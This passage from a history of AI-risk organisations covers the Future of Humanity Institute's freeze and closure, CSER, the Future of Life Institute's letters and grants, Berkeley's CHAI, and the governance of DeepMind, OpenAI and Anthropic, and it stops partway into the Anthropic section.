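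Sandberg calls the money unrestricted, but Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied it alongside Open Philanthropy, lists fairly specific purposes. The largest parts were for a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, and for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The programme gave young researchers two years at the institute to find useful questions of their own.

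Open Philanthropy made the rest of the grant conditional on successful hiring, but the institute could appoint people only through the faculty. The faculty's administrators had limited capacity to process new posts, and the faculty later stopped most appointments. The institute still grew to around 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic, but Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant remained unspent.

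### The freeze and the governance group's exit

One of the institute's administrators counted 308 emails to get a small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved the money, and "the Oxford" became a joke unit for that amount of work. In a more serious case early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, wanted to extend a Covid-19 forecasting project he had led to the whole world before a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers, among other things, and the university found it too difficult to accept the grant, so the expansion never happened.

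In late 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. It occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiation, and Open Philanthropy lists a $3.1 million grant for research scholars in 2021. But most of the institute's contracts lasted only two or three years, so it shrank quickly once it could not replace people who left. By June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017.

Dafoe's group, by then called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions, but GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* (2021) gives a different immediate cause. DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job, and the university told the group that he could not hold both posts and that its status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. The group had already considered leaving, because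 an independent nonprofit would have much less administration, and most of its members worked outside Oxford anyway.

The two accounts are compatible, but each writer had a reason for their emphasis. GovAI had reason to be polite in 2021 because it still needed the university's approval for some of the institute's staff to help it. Sandberg no longer needed to be polite because he was writing after the faculty had decided to close the institute.

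Independence gave GovAI more freedom in hiring, fundraising and planning new programmes, according to its annual report for 2021, and the group raised $3.8 million for its next few years. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, agreed to act as its fiscal sponsor and handle its money and legal obligations, so GovAI did not have to build an administration from scratch. Ben Garfinkel took over as acting director and Dafoe became president. GovAI kept its office in the same Oxford building as the institute.

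Leaving the university also raised a question about independence from companies. A reader of GovAI's announcement asked how a centre with a DeepMind employee as co-leader would handle research on regulating companies such as Alphabet, which owns DeepMind. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision, and that it wanted a board on which no single group from industry, policy or academia held a majority. Its published policy at the time was to accept no money from private companies. These rules cover individual decisions and donations, but ties to companies could still subtly influence which subjects the staff choose to study.

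### Closure

To keep the institute alive, its senior staff considered hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university as GovAI had. Many were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. They also discussed a transfer to the Faculty of Physics, which they suspected the philosophers of blocking. They asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which university officials apparently resented. For a few months in 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried seemed likely to become a major funder of this kind of research, but his business collapsed that autumn in a fraud that damaged the reputations of those associated with him.

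In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion of blunt speech, he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said that he liked the sentence and believed it, and used a racial slur when describing how others would hear it. Émile Torres, a critic of the institute's ideas, had found the email, and Bostrom expected it to become public. In the apology he called the email disgusting and repudiated it, and wrote that he had no expertise on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Some of his colleagues disapproved of the apology.

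Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. The university suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact colleagues while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who asked him to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The freeze began more than two years before anyone outside the old mailing list was discussing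 the email, so the email cannot explain the freeze, though it may have made a rescue harder.

Press coverage of the closure focused on the people around the institute. The *Guardian* called Bostrom "Elon Musk-backed" in its headline and recounted the scandals of effective altruism. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of the institute's research was poor and perhaps harmful, because it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks and neglected the institutions and incentives that produce them. In Ough's example, a researcher worried about pandemics can work on better protective equipment, or can ask why societies tolerate factory farms that breed new diseases. Former staff usually reply that such deeper causes are worth studying, but that a small institute is unlikely to change them soon.

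### The case against the institute

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty, but some of the people who had run it thought it had caused many of its own problems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator there from 2011 who later directed a similar centre at Cambridge, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". By his account, relations improved when he began meeting the faculty's head of administration once a month, and nearly everything the institute wanted was possible, though sometimes by a different procedure.

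The offences were mostly small. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that staff used Gmail instead of university email and travelled without filing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. None of this would justify closing a research institute, but it used up goodwill that FHI needed for larger requests.

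Cotton-Barratt made a more serious criticism when he resigned in August 2021, in a letter to Bostrom that he shared with colleagues. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant, but said it had set the institute back administratively by about a year. He has since said he wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

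Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, said that philosophers judged one another by papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's staff cared about ideas that might improve the world. The institute also grew larger than the faculty responsible for it, and most of its staff were not philosophers, which would make most university departments uncomfortable.

Other organisations have fared better in the same faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied some of the same questions in a more conventional academic style, outlasted Bostrom's institute there. The faculty has also housed the Institute for Ethics in AI since 2021, when a donation from the financier Stephen Schwarzman launched it, according to that institute's *About the Institute* page. The philosophers therefore had no general objection to research on AI or the far future, or to private money.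 These cases fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the conduct of Bostrom's institute mattered, though neither of the other two posed quite the same problem for the faculty's administrators.

Most of the public evidence comes from the institute's former staff. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement, and the faculty's chair declined to comment. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the freeze was a deliberate attempt to throttle their work, but none could show him why the faculty would want that. The available facts also fit a less sinister explanation, that a small administration could not cope with a fast-growing institute and had little reason to do it favours. Toby Ord, who had worked at the institute for many years, called the closure "overdetermined" at the staff's farewell gathering.

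### Sandberg's lessons

Sandberg ends the final report with advice for anyone who wants to start a similar organisation. He thinks the institute's greatest strength was working on subjects before they became fashionable and staying with them. That takes stability, so he considers long-term money with few conditions more valuable than a large sum. The institute's accounts support this view, since Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* while the Martin School was paying a few hundred thousand pounds a year, and much of the £13.3 million offer achieved nothing.

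Sandberg also recommends hiring from many disciplines and ignoring formal credentials where possible. Oxford made it nearly impossible for the institute to appoint senior people whose home discipline was outside philosophy, and the demand for a conventional academic background sometimes kept the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups. Sandberg wants administrators to understand the research. The institute's best administrators joined in the discussions and helped write papers.

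Sandberg accepts part of the blame for the closure. He and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics and several times badly misjudged how other parts of the university would take their messages. He advises future founders to find friendly insiders who can explain each side to the other. The institute also kept the informal habits of a small group for too long. It held few planning meetings and gave little weight to hierarchy, which suited four researchers in neighbouring offices much better than forty people in separate teams.

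Sandberg's most debatable recommendation is to use short contracts. Universities find it almost impossible to dismiss people, so contracts of two or three years let the institute take chances on unusual candidates. It offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of the people it hired. Sandberg thinks this policy favoured people who loved the work over those who wanted a career. It must also have put off good researchers with families or secure jobs elsewhere. Short contracts made the institute easy to close too, because the faculty only had to wait for them to end.

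Sandberg doubts that anyone could recreate the institute by copying its organisational structure. He quotes a colleague who thought the institute depended entirely on a few rare people and the intellectual culture they created, and that an administrator who reproduced only the structure would gain nothing. By 2025 Ord and several former colleagues from the institute were working at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and is based in Oxford but not affiliated with the university.

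## Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley: organisations set up by senior scientists

Between 2012 and 2016, three more organisations opened. Their founders included a former president of the Royal Society, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a computer scientist who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. These founders had the standing to make other scientists listen, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom had lacked when they began. Jaan Tallinn, who was already giving money to MIRI, helped to found two of the three.

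### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Martin Rees, Tallinn and Huw Price, a professor of philosophy at Cambridge, announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012. Burden recounts that Rees had compared the belief in a coming singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect believers to rise to heaven, in his book *Our Final Century*. This made him an unlikely founder, but his reason for wanting the centre did not depend on a singularity. The South China Morning Post quotes him as saying that the main threats to human existence now come from people and no longer from nature. Those threats include engineered viruses as well as AI, and CSER set out to study both.

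The founders announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a post from the following year. Tallinn then gave seed money for lectures, workshops, public outreach and grant applications. CRASSH, a Cambridge centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities, agreed to house CSER and handle its logistics. Price also asked Bostrom's staff for help. One of them became acting manager, and part of Tallinn's donation went to Oxford to pay for that person's time. Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers joined the advisory board before CSER had a research team.

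A second Cambridge organisation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, opened in October 2016, funded by a ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The centre studies the effects of AI on society in general, so catastrophic risk is only one part of its work.

### The Future of Life Institute

Max Tegmark, a physicist and cosmologist at MIT, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014 with the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Tallinn, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, who later worked at DeepMind. They set it up as an independent nonprofit. Volunteers were still running it in January 2015, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

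FLI's founders had influential allies from the start. In April 2014 Tegmark, Hawking, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) includes the article in a chronology of how the idea of superintelligence spread. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that he was less interested in what people think about AI than in what they do about it, and that FLI was bringing leading AI researchers together with economists and lawyers to discuss it.

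### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The discussion took place at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn funded it and CSER helped organise it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind, so an AI researcher would have seen mostly colleagues' names on the invitation.

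About 70 people came. FLI invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that the organisers at first would not release a complete list of participants, because they wanted researchers to speak candidly.

After a morning of general talks, the first long session was about the economy and jobs. On the second morning the speakers discussed how and when somebody might build human-level AI. Under the programme, they were to leave questions about the machines' goals until four o'clock. That afternoon's session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gave the talks, and Vinge, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg sat on the panel. The participants had spent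 a day and a half on more respectable subjects before reaching this one, which many of their colleagues found embarrassing. The last morning was about law, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. Aguirre later remembered the mood as positive and collegial, according to Magzter's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*.

### The open letter

The conference produced an open letter and a much longer list of research priorities. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues, 2015), begins with the field's recent successes, such as speech recognition and machine translation, and suggests that AI might help to end disease and poverty. It then recommends more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions avoiding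 "potential pitfalls" once, but does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control.

The list of priorities was bolder and discussed machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Pueyo quotes its remark that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of building such a machine is negligible.

By 11 January more than 70 scientists had signed the letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists among the signatories Russell, Horvitz, the president of the field's main American association, the founders of DeepMind and all three founders of CSER, including Rees. Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, also found Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers on neural networks. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, puts the eventual total at over 8,000. Belfield, who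 worked at CSER, counts the letter among the community's achievements.

The letter's wording explains much of this success, because a researcher could agree with all of it and still think that talk of extinction was nonsense. Engineers have ordinary reasons for wanting software to do what they meant. A mortgage company's program, for example, might break privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. Selman, who contributed to both the letter and the list, told Popular Science that such problems concerned him more than an AI takeover, which was "not that big of a worry for us". He wanted the letter to calm the fear that journalists were spreading, but he thought that a few people should investigate whether a takeover was possible at all, as a few physicists might calculate the effects of some cosmic disaster.

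Selman's doubts came from experience with problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more variables. He therefore did not expect extra computing power to make a machine suddenly and enormously more intelligent. This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion that relies on faster hardware alone, but a weaker one against a machine that finds better methods. Selman also thought it unclear whether computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, and suspected there might be fundamental barriers. That doubt has not held up, since by 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and proving famous open conjectures.

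People who feared superintelligence had no trouble signing either, since the letter called for research they wanted. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who had compared statements by prominent sceptics and believers. Krakovna was encouraged that both groups said nobody should panic or ban AI research, and that a couple of bright people should start working on the problem.

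### What the compromise cost

The two groups agreed only about the first few researchers. People who think superintelligence may kill everyone will want hundreds of people working on the problem, and may eventually want companies to slow down, while people who think the danger is imaginary will want neither. The letter did not address these questions, so signing it did not show how dangerous a signatory thought AI was. LeCun signed the letter and did not contradict it when, some years later, he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", as Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports.

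The letter also did not recommend that the companies change anything. It only recommended that somebody do safety research as well, so DeepMind's founders could sign it and go on making their systems more capable. Pueyo makes the more political criticism that researchers on superintelligence treated hostile AI as a programming fault and did not question the economic system in which firms were developing it. Pueyo argues that an AI that worked as intended to increase a firm's growth could also be disastrous for people. FLI had invited economists and lawyers to Puerto Rico, but a letter that challenged the companies' business would have lost some of its most valuable signatures.

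Although the letter was cautiously worded, several outlets presented it as a plan to protect humanity from machines. Krakovna told Popular Science that this coverage alarmed her. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible. The magazine took her side and accused other journalists of lying. It then had to update its article because Musk had just given FLI $10 million and said in a video that civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes.

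For FLI, though, the letter's benefits probably outweighed these drawbacks. It brought in the money, and it let researchers say they worked on AI safety and point to the most eminent people in their field, which MIRI had never been able to offer.

### Musk's $10 million

Musk said he donated because of the signatures. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) carries the announcement of 15 January, in which he says, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and adds that he agrees with them. Going by what Selman had said that week, some of the signatories were less worried than Musk took them to be.

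FLI used the money for a competition open to applicants worldwide. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for subjects such as economics, law and policy, according to CSER (2015). Individuals and small teams could propose projects, and larger groups could propose a new centre for policy and forecasting. FLI planned to spend about $6 million in the first round and received almost 300 proposals, which it sent to expert reviewers. Open Philanthropy's staff worked closely with FLI during the review. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains that Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff concluded that there were more good proposals than Musk's money could pay for.

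In July 2015 FLI chose 37 teams to fund, roughly one applicant in eight. Future of Life Institute's *And the winners are* (2015) gives the total as about $7 million over three years. One award of about $1.5 million was for a joint centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names Bostrom's institute and CSER as the recipients. The other teams received an average of around $150,000 each. A study of how people could keep meaningful control of AI weapons received $136,000, and Russell received about $340,000.

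Grants of this size can support a student or some of a professor's time, but they cannot create permanent jobs. Many small grants still had an advantage over one big grant for building the field, because they gave dozens of groups in ordinary university departments a reason to try the subject. Like the letter, the grants covered a broad range of topics, including weapons and the economy. Research on those topics may be useful, but much of it has little bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence. Musk soon backed a much larger project when he helped to found OpenAI in December 2015.

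### The Asilomar principles

FLI held its second big meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Those attending worked on a list of principles for AI, and FLI kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

The principles went further than the 2015 letter. 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) reprints some of them, including one that says advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and deserves planning and resources to match. Another refers to "catastrophic or existential risks". A third is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus. A sceptic could support all of these, because none of them says that superintelligence is likely. But nine out of ten participants now accepted words that the organisers had kept out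 of the letter, and several thousand AI researchers signed the principles, including Bengio and LeCun. The mild letter may have made this easier, although AI had also improved a great deal in those two years.

Belfield counts more than a dozen sets of AI principles that other groups published afterwards. It is hard to know how many of these Asilomar influenced, since companies and governments had their own reasons to write such documents. The Asilomar principles also had no means of enforcement. One says that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", but signatories could decide for themselves what, if anything, to do about it.

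### Buterin's gift and the move to advocacy

Until 2021 FLI was a small organisation that had mostly given away donors' money. That year Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who had also supported MIRI, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than sixty times Musk's donation. Invested at an assumed return of 4 per cent, the full sum would have earned about $27 million a year. In July 2021 FLI announced a new $25 million programme of research grants funded by Buterin's donation.

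The gift made FLI far less dependent on other people's goodwill. In 2015 it had needed DeepMind's founders on its committee and could hardly have published anything they would refuse to sign. By 2023 it could ask companies like theirs to pause their largest projects, and in 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

Money was not the only cause, because FLI had begun to campaign well before Buterin's gift. In July 2015 it published an open letter on autonomous weapons, which some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers have signed, by Belfield's count. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about small drones that kill people. AI companies were also advancing much faster by 2023, so a conference about "opportunities and challenges" would have seemed too mild. But a campaign against large companies needs lawyers, lobbyists and publicity over many years, and after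 the gift FLI could pay for them. Its staff in Brussels lobbied for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems such as the models behind ChatGPT. The final law covers them, though others had also asked for this.

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI had learned of the newspaper's views only during later checks and had withdrawn the offer at once. FLI had been founded on the reputations of its scientists, and the story did those reputations some damage even though FLI made no grant.

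By 2026 FLI had more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It had also changed its allies. In March 2026 it published a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI, and the supporters included trade unionists, churches and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The same month, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with FLI on protecting families from harmful chatbots. This coalition reaches many more voters than a list of computer scientists. Some of the harms on FLI's agenda are much less severe than extinction, so it is still making compromises to widen its support, but now with politicians and the public.

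### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Stuart Russell brought the subject into a computer science department. He was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and many younger researchers had learned the field from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Norvig. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the university. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) dates the launch to 29 August 2016. His partners included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan from his own department, the Berkeley psychologist Tom Griffiths, and Selman, who wanted to do this research even though he doubted that AI would take over.

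CHAI's founders wanted to study how a machine could learn what people value. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes a person's behaviour and works out what reward that person seems to be pursuing. This is difficult because people make mistakes. If a man runs for a train and misses it, a machine that assumed he had achieved what he intended would wrongly conclude that he wanted to miss it. The founders also planned to study goals that use words without exact definitions, such as "health" and "death".

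Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to start the centre. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explains that Russell seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of his seniority. The funder's staff hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety research as a normal part of AI. Their study of earlier fields had also led them to believe that donors who successfully built a new field had very often funded academic centres.

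Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had committed most of this or soon would, and did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but competition for those grants was strong and Open Philanthropy decided not to wait. It knew of no other donor likely to give much soon. The centre therefore depended on Open Philanthropy, which later became a very important donor to Bostrom's institute too.

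The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so he still had to raise more money. Open Philanthropy estimated only a 50 per cent chance that, after two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

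CHAI was still operating at Berkeley in 2026, though the latest annual report on CHAI's website covers the year to May 2023. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre also remained open at Cambridge.

CSER and CHAI have outlived Bostrom's institute, which Oxford closed in 2024, and this may be partly because of their position inside their universities. CSER's first host, unlike Oxford's philosophy faculty, was used to mixing disciplines, and two of CSER's founders were senior Cambridge figures who knew how the university worked. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed CSER for several years, also knew Oxford's difficulties at first hand. Russell's case was simpler, because his colleagues and students were computer scientists who could publish at the usual conferences. That makes CHAI easier for a university to keep, but it also exposes its researchers to the pressure to work on conventional topics that Bostrom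 had wanted to escape. Neither centre began with an offer as large as Open Philanthropy's to Bostrom's institute, so neither put the same strain on its administrators.

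## DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: companies whose founders cited the risk

While academics were opening these centres, other people who feared superintelligence founded DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) to build it. All three became frontier AI companies, with far more money than the charities and university centres that shared their founders' worries. The founders expected commercial pressure, so they tried to give final authority to someone other than investors.

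### The argument for building it

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email, which became public in a later lawsuit, contains most of the argument that if somebody will build superintelligence anyway, it matters who does. A careful company in the lead can delay a release for tests that a careless one would skip. Its researchers can study the newest models, and governments will consult it when they write rules.

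Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had a more specific plan, quoted in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He wanted developers to analyse their systems in detail as AI approached a dangerous level, with help from the world's best mathematicians, and he had already raised the idea with one of them, Terence Tao. The essay speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could check their work without hurrying.

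The plan depends on having a lead, because a company can stop only for as long as it stays ahead of its nearest rival, which might be almost two years or only a month. Each new competitor, however careful, tends to shorten the time that the others can stop for. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, extra teams could likewise increase the danger.

A careful company can increase the risk of catastrophe by entering the race if its entry makes every developer hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20 per cent and a careful one with a probability of 10 per cent. If the careful company enters and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 per cent to about 17 per cent. But if the added hurry raises the risk from either winner by five percentage points, the total is about 22 per cent,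 which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out, even though it is still safer than its rivals.

The history of the three companies lends this objection some support. Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he did not trust Google with DeepMind's technology, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after years of disagreement with its leaders. A reader commenting on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* pointed out that the front-runners were all "AI Safety companies" and concluded that the safety community had created the race. The reader added that ChatGPT had drawn billions into AI from people who would otherwise have ignored it.

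That probably goes too far. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google and Meta had their own reasons to develop it. Nobody can say by how many years the three companies sped up AI development. But a company that can take the lead can probably also make its rivals hurry, so its founders cannot easily claim that it greatly affects safety without speeding up development.

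### DeepMind and Google

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI equations Yudkowsky used as a warning. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Much of DeepMind's first money came from the same few people who were paying for research on the danger. The early investors included Thiel, whom the founders met through the Singularity Summit, as well as Tallinn and Musk.

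Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, the founders asked for a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* described a separate contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The agreement gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might build, meaning a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can.

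Google never named the board's members. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that the board met only once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk helped launch a competitor before the end of 2015.

DeepMind's leaders then spent several years negotiating for more independence. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, they proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post defending the change.

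DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company to Google. Afterwards, Google owned DeepMind and paid for its computers. The agreement stayed secret, so outsiders could not object if Google ignored it. It is unknown whether the clause on AGI would still bind Google.

### OpenAI as a nonprofit

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015. Earlier that year, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The founders chose a nonprofit because it has no shareholders and its directors must serve its charitable purpose. Backers pledged $1 billion but gave about $130 million, including $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017.

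In 2018 OpenAI published a charter committing it to stop competing with, and start helping, any other careful project that came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it was still releasing models in competition with Anthropic in late 2026.

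By then, donations could not pay for the computers. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, with several restrictions:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission.
- The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.
- Most directors could hold no financial stake, and only those without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

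Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive up to $1 billion. The cap was meant to share out the extraordinary wealth that AGI might produce. It did little to weaken ordinary commercial motives, because an investor who had made ten times their money could still gain from further profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

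### The board dismisses Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November the outsiders and Sutskever dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned.

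The directors gave almost no further explanation. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees also stood to lose money, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors.

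Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information or misled the board. She said, for example, that the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman misinformed them about the company's safety procedures. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its authority after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the board's decision to remove him. Altman then rejoined the board.

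OpenAI's governance structure gave the directors the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could overrule them when they used it. But the company's value depended on its staff, who could leave, and on Microsoft's computers, which Microsoft could use elsewhere. The directors might have kept more support if they had explained their decision on the first day, but they would still have been asking hundreds of people to accept a large personal loss.

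### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised computing power. The promise was not legally binding, and the managers who had made it also decided whether to grant the team's requests for computing power.

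That month the public also learned that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and could take back their shares if they refused. Alexander writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it.

### The restructuring of 2025

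OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees and others objected, as did the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there and could have gone to court. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the conversion that October.

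The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors under the new arrangement and can dismiss them. It received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth some $130 billion, which made it one of the world's richest charities. Microsoft received about 27 per cent. The new arrangement also removed the cap on investors' returns. The attorneys general obtained some new safeguards in exchange for their consent. The company's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.

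This protection is stronger than what the first plan offered, and two public officials can now enforce it, whereas nobody outside Google could enforce DeepMind's agreement. The main weakness is that the two boards have almost all the same members. The foundation's directors would often be correcting decisions they had made in their other role, and they know that most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats. The foundation also has a reason to favour growth, since its wealth rises with the share price.

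### Anthropic and its Trust

Dario Amodei had worried about superintelligence for years before he co-founded Anthropic. Alexander points out that in 2013 Amodei took part in a long conversation with Yudkowsky and others about MIRI's strategy. By 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI. In a podcast that year he said he feared an arms race in which safety would suffer, and hoped that the organisations developing AI would cooperate.

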